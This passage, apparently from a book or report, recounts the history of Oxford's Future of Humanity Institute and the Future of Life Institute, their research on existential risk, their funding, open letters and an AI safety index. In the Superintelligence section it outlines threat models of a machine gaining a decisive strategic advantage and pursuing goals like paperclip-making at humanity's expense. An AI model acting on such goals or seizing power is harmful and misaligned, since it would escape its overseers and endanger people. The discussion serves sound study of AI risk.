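The 2018 grant was about three times as large as that first £4 million, and the donation behind it was the largest the philosophy faculty had ever received. Much of the grant remained unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring and later stopped FHI from hiring at all. Even so, FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic.

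### People and topics

FHI's researchers had no teaching duties. Once the institute had unrestricted funding, they could choose their own topics and set up their own groups. They spent most of their meetings discussing ideas and held very few to plan.

Contracts usually lasted two or three years. Sandberg explains that the university found it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual people. FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30% of those it hired. He thought the arrangement favoured people who loved the work over careerists. But it must also have deterred people with families to support, and established academics who would have had to give up a permanent post.

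The group tried to find a neglected subject, show that researchers could make progress on it, attract other people to it and then move on. Human enhancement was still popular with academics and the public in 2010, but FHI's members had decided that it would matter less in the coming years than global catastrophes and AI. They hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, which became FHI's largest team.

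### Reasoning without a date

The distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gave the example of a traveller who might be anywhere an hour into her journey but will almost certainly have reached her destination after five.

He applied the same idea to technology in his "technological completion conjecture". It holds that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding and laws can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones people eventually gain. Bostrom acknowledged that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult ever to develop, or people might never get around to developing it.

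If the conjecture is roughly right, researchers can learn about the eventual state of technology by asking what the laws of physics allow. Eric Drexler, an engineer who joined FHI in 2011, had pioneered this method, now known as exploratory engineering. It uses established physics to work out what a machine could do, even if nobody can build it yet. This gives a lower bound on what future technology can achieve, but doesn't show when anyone will achieve it or whether anyone will want to.

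FHI's work also included an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall of how high the natural risk of human extinction could be, given how long people have already survived. Suppose the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes were 1 in 10,000 a year. The chance of surviving 200,000 years, roughly the age of our species, would then be 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The true risk is therefore probably much lower. People have no such long record of surviving the risks from their own inventions, which is one reason FHI concentrated on those risks.

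#### Considerations that overturn a plan

Much of FHI's work was a search for what Bostrom called crucial considerations, facts or arguments that would change the direction of a plan rather than just its details. Bostrom's talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014) describes a hiker who is carefully working out the best route and how much water to carry, then notices that the compass needle has come loose. The calculations are now worthless because they all relied on the compass.

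Several such considerations can pull in opposite directions. Bostrom's example was whether to fund research on advanced nanotechnology:

1. It could improve medicine and provide clean energy, so fund it.
2. It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, so don't.
3. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will develop it, so fund it.
4. Responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave them less time to prepare for the dangers, so don't.
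5. Nobody will prepare seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts early will take longer to finish, which allows more time to prepare. So fund it now.
6. Superintelligent AI could protect people from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology couldn't protect them from AI. It would be better for AI to come first, so don't.
7. Opposing the research would antagonise scientists whose help will matter later, so work with them instead.

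Bostrom saw no reason to think that the seventh step was the last. This is a serious weakness in the method, because someone who stops at an even-numbered step will do the opposite of someone who stops one step earlier, and neither can tell who has stopped in the right place.

Bostrom based his partial solution on chess programs. A program can't calculate every possible game to the end, so it looks some moves ahead and then evaluates the position by rough signs, such as how many pieces each side has. For humanity's future, he suggested the rough rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

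The reasoning behind the rule comes from a paper he published in 2003. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future's value, while reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of it, as much as avoiding a delay of ten million years. Even if a billion years is a thousand times too long, safety still matters far more than speed. The conclusion depends on giving the well-being of people who don't yet exist the same weight as that of people alive today, which many people reject.

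#### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg studied a problem that arises when any member of a group can act alone. Suppose ten careful, well-meaning laboratories each know how to make a dangerous virus, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it would be safe to publish the instructions. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one will publish is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

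They called this the "unilateralist's curse" and recommended that people in this position defer to the group's judgement or set up institutions to coordinate the decision. The same reasoning applies to AI companies deciding whether to release a dangerous model, whenever that happens.

### *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk, but the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). He had calculated in the 1990s when computers would match the brain, but he wrote in the preface that his argument did not assume a breakthrough was near or that anyone could predict its date with any precision. He discussed timing in the opening chapters and spent most of the book on what would happen after machines reached human level.

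He did think the surveyed experts were too confident that human-level AI would arrive this century. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence reading group 2*, he objected that a 10% chance of its still not existing by 2075, or even 2100, "seems too low". Given the progress of the past few years, that correction seems to go in the wrong direction, but the rest of the book doesn't depend on it.

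The main argument begins with how capable machines could become. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of one chapter, electronic components can run ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. A computer also doesn't have to fit inside a skull. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the full list of ten advantages, which includes benefits of software, such as being easy to copy. These comparisons show that the brain is far from the physical limit, but they don't show how to write a program that uses the hardware well.

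Bostrom then asked how quickly a machine might go from human level to far beyond it. He expressed the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does most of the improving itself, optimisation power may grow in proportion to its intelligence. In that case, its intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady pace. Forecasters in 2026 still disagree about which of these cases fits AI research.

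The speed of the change affects who ends up in control. If it takes days, the first project to succeed could gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate the world. If it takes decades, rivals will have time to catch up. The leading American companies are now so closely matched that one of them would probably need a very rapid takeoff, or some way of holding back its rivals, to gain that much power.

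Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind or wise. He combined this with a version of Omohundro's claim that most goals give a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including the things people need to survive. It does this because its designers failed to give it any reason to spare people, not because it hates them.

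Bostrom concluded that people would have to solve the problem of controlling such a machine before they built it, since they might not get a second attempt. He could leave the date open because, if the control problem is hard, it is worth starting on early even if nobody knows when the machine will be built.

The book became a bestseller and introduced people to the idea of AI risk. Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. FHI's income rose sharply afterwards.

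Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, was less impressed. In *Machine learning futures 6* (2016), he compared an intelligence explosion to the history of machine tools. Engineers long ago built tools that could make more precise tools than people could make by hand, and precision then improved enormously until it reached physical limits. Engineers can measure precision by how far a part departs from its design. Bostrom had no comparable definition of intelligence and, Lawrence complained, often combined different aspects of it into worst-case scenarios.

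This objection has become stronger as AI has developed. Today's models are far better at mathematics than at office work, a gap that is hard to describe with a single quantity called intelligence. But even if the objection is right, a machine that was brilliant at hacking and persuasion and mediocre at everything else could still do great harm.

Drexler criticised the same argument from inside FHI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that companies could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from a collection of specialised AI services, without a single agent pursuing its own goal. Sandberg thinks this anticipated much of what followed. It did anticipate that companies would sell AI as a service that answers requests. But customers also want systems that can pursue a goal for days without supervision, and companies have built those too.

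### When the calculation may be wrong

A very small estimate of risk can be less reassuring than it looks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which a journal published in its final form in 2010, pointed out that a scientific report doesn't give the probability of a disaster. It gives the probability of a disaster *if the report's argument is sound*. Someone who wants the actual probability must also allow for a mistake:

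P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the disaster happens, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the figure in the report.

Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, there is a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The probability is then:

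P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the scientists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the overall risk would still be about one in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they have made a mistake.

#### How often arguments fail

One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cited a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Some of those retractions would be for fraud, and physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

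"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible mistakes in a risk estimate into three kinds: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain an error. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody knew that radioactive decay was heating it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. A calculation error destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

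If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are adequate, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Even if each has a 99.9% chance of being right, there is still a 0.3% chance that at least one is wrong.

#### The particle colliders

The paper's main example was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, such as by creating a black hole or a form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. Physicists had calculated that the risk from such matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in New York State, was less than two in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

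The argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Moon or the visible stars. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that even if such collisions destroyed nearly every planet, anyone alive to consider the question would be living on one that had survived.

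Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw in the argument and got a risk of less than one in a trillion a year. This was even lower than the earlier estimate, so the conclusion that the collider was safe still held.

That result depends on the weakest part of the method, P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. An argument can be wrong while its conclusion is true, and nobody has a good way of estimating how often this happens. Lowering P(X | not A) in the worked example from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the total risk to about two in a billion, only twice the report's figure.

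Ord and colleagues thought the burden of proof lay with the physicists. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, they supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, that limits the acceptable probability of destroying the Earth to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no justification for assuming that it was. A physicist might reply that scientists have no more reason to expect disaster from this experiment than from thousands of others, so the risk would be far below 0.15% even if the argument were flawed. The collider has since run for years without harm, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave.

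A better safeguard is to have several independent arguments. Physicists studying the danger of black holes at the Geneva collider gave three. The first was that the black holes should evaporate almost at once. The second was that any that didn't evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have revealed any danger from charged black holes long ago. The third was that, if both of those arguments failed, dangerous black holes made by cosmic rays should already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing and they were fully independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. In practice they share some physics, so the chance would be higher.

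#### Does the argument prove too much?

One objection is that nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two dangers cancel out. They also considered the possibility that their own method was wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was and that the report's figure should stand, the risk in the worked example would be about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or one in ten million, which is a hundred times the original figure.

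The same problem arises when a court has to decide whether an experiment is safe. At an FHI conference, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A judge can't check the physics but can reasonably suspect that the chance of a mistake in it is much larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

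*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the method changes estimates of AI risk much less, because they are not tiny to begin with. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put extinction risk at 0.38% and the AI experts put it at 3%. Someone who trusts the superforecasters but sees a 10% chance that their reasoning is flawed, and would accept the experts' figure if it were, should estimate the risk at 0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.64%. This is less than twice the superforecasters' figure. The correction can lower a high estimate, since a flawed argument may have exaggerated the danger.

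### Freeze and closure

FHI had to hire, travel and spend money under the philosophy faculty's rules. Its staff worked out that getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails after both the funder and the university had approved it. They jokingly named this amount of work "the Oxford".

The faculty had complaints too. Ough reports that staff used Gmail instead of the university's email, travelled without filling in risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card and left the faculty with the monthly bill. These were small offences, but Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough of a deeper disagreement, in which the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals and FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. By then FHI had grown larger than the faculty, and most of its researchers weren't philosophers.

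In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Jan Kulveit, who had led a Covid forecasting project there, was offered money to extend it worldwide, but the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened. In 2021 Dafoe's governance team left the university and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

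In January 2023, Bostrom learned that a critic, Émile P. Torres, had found an email Bostrom had sent to an online discussion group in 1996, when he was 23. In it he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, said that he believed this, and used a racial slur in describing how others would interpret the statement. Bostrom published the email himself, apologized, and said he completely repudiated it. He blamed unequal access to education, food and healthcare for some differences in cognitive ability, and said that whether genes also played a part was outside his expertise. Some of his colleagues found the apology insensitive, and critics saw it as further evidence against him.

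The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it believed his apology was sincere. Later that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford has explained little. It said in a statement that the decision followed a regular review of how best to organise research, and acknowledged FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom told Ough that the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and said that the email had nothing to do with the decision. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" in the faculty, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. Sandberg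 described a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy.

He also accepted part of the blame. He wrote that FHI had not put enough effort into university politics, had several times badly misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and had kept an informal structure that no longer worked once the institute had grown.

Other former staff were harsher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom thought it well-meaning but said it set FHI back administratively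 by about a year.

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from FHI's side, and the faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, so outsiders can't tell how reasonable the freeze was. Former staff had less reason to criticize FHI than to complain about Oxford, so their criticisms of FHI carry more weight. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in a more conventional academic style, was still operating in the same faculty after FHI closed. So the faculty's rules didn't make such work impossible, but they were a poor fit for the way FHI worked.

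### Where the people and the work went

By November 2024, according to Ough, Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, Armstrong had co-founded a company trying to build safer AI, and Sandberg had joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Drexler was still working on AI strategy. Bostrom had published *Deep Utopia*, about how people might find meaning if superintelligence goes well, and had become principal researcher at the new Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

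Some people took FHI's concerns into AI companies long before it closed. Jan Leike, who had worked at FHI, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. He later led alignment work at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic. Owain Evans helped create a widely used test of whether models give true answers.

Others started or shaped organisations. Katja Grace, Evans and others began the project that became AI Impacts. Ó hÉigeartaigh became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Sandberg also credits Jason Matheny, a former FHI member, with starting the forecasting tournaments that eventually produced the superforecasters.

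It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without FHI. Sandberg acknowledges that FHI's outside associates did most of the work of attracting other researchers to many of these fields, while FHI gave them a meeting place and a stable base. FHI's technical reports are still available in its *Archived Papers*, which begin with a 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophic risks and end with Sandberg's history of the institute.

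## The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) shares most of the Future of Humanity Institute's worries, but it concentrates on persuading people to act, through conferences, open letters, grant programmes and, in 2026, an advertising campaign. Since 2015 it has argued that people should take precautions now because nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. The precautions it asks for have become far more demanding, starting with a few million dollars of research and now including a ban on superintelligence.

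### A nonprofit with no university above it

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics. According to FLI's *Our history*, they launched it at MIT that May but set it up as an independent American nonprofit. No university faculty could therefore stop it from hiring or raising money, as Oxford's philosophy faculty later stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from doing.

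Because FLI was independent, it also started without staff. In 2015 volunteers did all the work, which Open Philanthropy considered somewhat risky. FLI had no press officer, for example, when it announced its first grants. It now has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. Tegmark is its chair, and Aguirre is its president and chief executive.

#### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015, soon after FLI's first conference, Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). FLI invited proposals and received nearly 300. In July it chose 37 teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

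Musk supplied only about $6 million of that. Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million, and FLI kept the other $4 million of Musk's pledge for later. The extra money also let FLI fund more one-year projects. FLI had to pay out Musk's donation at $2 million a year for three years, so with that money alone it could have funded hardly any one-year projects without leaving part of the budget unspent.

The winners included teams working on how AI could learn what people want by watching them, how it could explain its decisions, and how people could keep control of AI weapons. Some of the money went to researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

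Open Philanthropy was pleased with the choices but had some complaints. FLI was advising it on the quality of the proposals while also asking it for money, and fewer proposals were very strong than FLI's estimate had implied. FLI also told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why deep learning, the training of large neural networks, received a smaller share of the grants than its importance in AI research suggested. Every leading AI system now depends on deep learning, so this was a real gap in the first big programme of AI safety grants. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was one of the advisers who helped Open Philanthropy read the applications.

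#### Buterin's gift

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI a much larger sum with no conditions. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* shows that it had $537.1 million at the start of 2022. Most of this presumably came from Buterin, whom FLI calls its largest donor by far. The figures for later years come from two editions of FLI's *Finances*.

| Year | Donations received | Grants to other organisations | Total spending | Net assets at year's end |
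|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $22,000 | $372.7 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $9.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $85,000 | About $8 million | About $17 million | – |
| 2025 | – | $26.7 million | $46.2 million | – |

FLI also lost $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, more than a quarter of what it had at the start of the year.

FLI had only $1.2 million at the end of 2023 and raised very little over the next two years, yet it spent $63 million in that time. FLI explains that an endowment covered the difference. The most likely explanation is that much of the $372.7 million went to a related organisation that now holds the endowment, but the accounts do not name the recipients. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 2022 figure as money that reached outside researchers.

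FLI does not accept money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build AGI. It says Buterin has no part in its decisions. Tallinn's role is more complicated because he has been both a donor and a director from the beginning. FLI once named him as the only exception to its statement that donors do not influence its positions. It now says he takes part as one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others.

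### Precautions without a date

*Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), reports that most of the AI researchers at FLI's first conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, while some experts thought it was centuries away. Because the necessary safety research might take decades, FLI concluded that it was prudent to start immediately. FLI's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* compares this to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely, as long as the chance isn't negligible.

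The comparison works well for cheap precautions. If a policy costs £300 a year and would pay out £300,000, the owner gains on average if the yearly chance of a fire is above 1 in 1,000, and few owners need a careful forecast to decide. At £60,000 a year, the chance would have to be above 1 in 5. The more a precaution costs, the more the decision depends on the probability, which FLI's argument leaves open.

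#### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for it, according to the Cambridge existential risk centre that helped to organise it (CSER, 2015). The organisers kept out the press and barred participants from repeating anyone's remarks without permission, so that people from rival companies could speak freely.

The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) kept the timing of advanced AI separate from its consequences. One morning, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and others discussed how and when someone might create human-level AI. That afternoon, Bostrom, Musk and others discussed whether an intelligence explosion could happen and what people could do in advance to make it go well.

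The conference produced a list of research priorities and an open letter supporting them. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and Musk said their agreement had persuaded him to donate. People who disagreed by decades about when advanced AI would arrive could all sign, because the letter called only for research. The guess of "before 2060" is much weaker evidence than the surveys of the time, since the organisers chose the guests and FLI gives neither the wording of the question nor a count of the answers.

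FLI held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar, California, and drew up 23 principles for AI from it. One principle is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts have reached no consensus on them. California's legislature endorsed the principles the following year.

This advice has held up well, especially in mathematics, where AI has moved decades ahead of researchers' forecasts. But it guards only against ruling out very powerful AI, not against being too confident that such AI is about to arrive.

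#### Asking Europe to plan ahead

In June 2020 FLI published an open letter to the European Commission, which was preparing its AI law. More than 120 people signed the letter, including several leading AI researchers. They asked the Commission to consider AI's future capabilities as well as its existing ones, and to resist industry lobbying.

The Commission's proposal nevertheless left out general-purpose models, and Tegmark raised the subject in the European Parliament in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The letter did not predict ChatGPT, but legislators would have had less to rewrite if the Commission had followed its advice. FLI's influence on the final text is much harder to judge, since ChatGPT's success would have made legislators consider general-purpose models anyway.

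FLI has used scenarios too. Its 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* depicts small, cheap drones that choose and kill their own targets, but it doesn't estimate how likely this is. By FLI's count, the film has more than 100 million views, and campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting on weapons in November 2017.

#### Metaculus

In 2015 Aguirre also founded Metaculus, one of the main sites for numerical forecasts on such questions, with the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright. Metaculus is separate from FLI, and FLI's letters do not rely on its forecasts. The two projects suit different parts of the problem, since a site like Metaculus can be used to score forecasts about next year's AI models but not to decide how much risk is acceptable.

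### The six-month pause

In March 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, FLI published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Other AI research could continue.

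The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The signatories included Musk and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk founded a new laboratory, xAI, later that year. But the letter started a worldwide argument about whether AI was developing too fast, and in October Tegmark spoke at the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings for American senators.

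Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who study the harm that AI already does. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied that the letter had misdirected attention towards imaginary "powerful digital minds". They worried about companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They thought talk of all-powerful machines also flattered the companies by exaggerating what their products could do and making people seem less responsible for the results. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose what data they use and answer for the harm their systems cause.

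Defenders could reply that the letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control, and that several of its proposals would help with both sets of problems. Bender and her colleagues themselves supported its call for ways to distinguish real from synthetic media. Companies that had to undergo audits and pay for damage they caused would have reason to avoid discrimination and fraud as well as disasters. But politicians have limited time, and a pause on models larger than GPT-4 would not have helped the people existing systems were already harming.

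The claim that powerful AI was imaginary has become less plausible since then. The objection about who holds power has become stronger because a few companies now control the leading models, and FLI now raises this objection in its own campaigns.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. A six-month pause was a modest request from a group that feared losing control of civilisation. Nobody had shown that six months was long enough to write safety rules, let alone solve the technical problems. Companies could also have kept improving their methods during the pause and used them as soon as it ended, which is largely why the AI Futures Project expected little from Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026. A pause by every laboratory in 2023 would probably have delayed AI progress more than Anthropic's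 did, because rivals would have stopped too and AI did much less of the research then.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

FLI's October 2025 statement dropped the fixed period. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control.

| | March 2023 letter | October 2025 statement |
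|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | Until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| Signatures | More than 30,000 | More than 700 at launch, over 130,000 within a few months |

The figures for the statement come from Diario Extra's *Piden poner fin al desarrollo de la superinteligencia artificial* and Key4biz's *Max Tegmark, chi è il fisico del MIT che vuole fermare l’AI*.

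The early signatories were unusually varied. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. The right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* described this as an attempt to reach President Trump's supporters.

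Sam Altman of OpenAI had said the previous month that superintelligence might be five years away. Tegmark told reporters that it made no difference whether it was two years or fifteen, because building it without regulation was unacceptable. The date still matters to whoever has to write the ban, though Tegmark may be right about what companies should be allowed to do. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would be too late if superintelligence were two years away, but not if it were fifteen.

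The scope of the ban is hard to define. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A company whose model proves important theorems but makes basic scheduling mistakes could argue that the model is not superintelligent. Regulators would need a lower, measurable threshold that applies before a system becomes dangerous. A ban on superintelligence would therefore have to restrict some systems that are not superintelligent, including some that would have been useful and harmless.

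The statement also doesn't explain who would decide when scientists agree or how to measure public support. Stuart Russell, who signed it, replied that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" and simply required adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think could cause human extinction. On that reading, the statement puts the burden of proof on the companies, much as drug regulators make manufacturers show that a medicine is safe. But drug companies can first run trials on a few hundred people, and nobody has a comparable test for whether people could control a superintelligence.

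The statement also exposed a division among people who worry about AI. Key4biz notes that some organisations are trying to make AGI safe to build, while others would rather nobody built it. Tegmark is firmly in the second group, although he supports AI made for particular purposes such as medicine.

Many opponents think a ban would only help China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made this argument against a moratorium in September 2026, according to NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Supporters usually reply that the United States and China could agree to stop together, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi have since discussed AI but have not agreed to stop anything. Training runs are also harder to count than missiles, so an AI treaty would need new ways to check that both sides were complying.

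### Grading the companies

FLI also presses for precautions by publishing grades for AI companies. A panel of seven outside experts assessed nine companies for the summer 2026 edition of FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The existential safety grade reflects how well companies are preparing to keep much more powerful AI under control.

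| Company | Overall grade (score) | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | – | F |

FLI's staff compiled evidence on each company from published documents, news reports and a questionnaire. Each reviewer then gave every company a letter grade in each domain, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. FLI converted the letters to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

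Small differences in the scores mean very little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the boundary. If all grades counted equally, one reviewer raising OpenAI's grade by a full letter in one domain would have added 1/42, or about 0.024, to its score, roughly enough to restore the C+. The gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 is far too large to explain this way.

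The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed. A D could mean everyone gave a D, or some gave a B and others an F. The panel also doesn't represent the full range of expert opinion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, are known for their serious concerns about advanced AI. Experts who thought superintelligence was far off might have been less troubled by a company with no plan for controlling it.

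A company can also score poorly because it is secretive rather than careless. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the questionnaire, and all four are among the bottom five. They may take fewer precautions, or the reviewers may not know about the ones they take. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies for publishing their models' weights, even though this lets customers add their own safety controls. The objection is fair for ordinary business uses, but publishing the weights usually lets customers remove safeguards too.

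The index is better evidence of what companies have promised and disclosed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Readers can check this by comparing the companies' old and new documents, even if they distrust the panel.

The grades can't show how likely a disaster is. A company with a C+ may be more dangerous than one with an F because its models are more powerful. No future event will settle whether Anthropic deserved a C+, so the reviewers can't build a track record as forecasters do. The grades also go out of date quickly. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's autumn pause in training and Anthropic's six-week delay.

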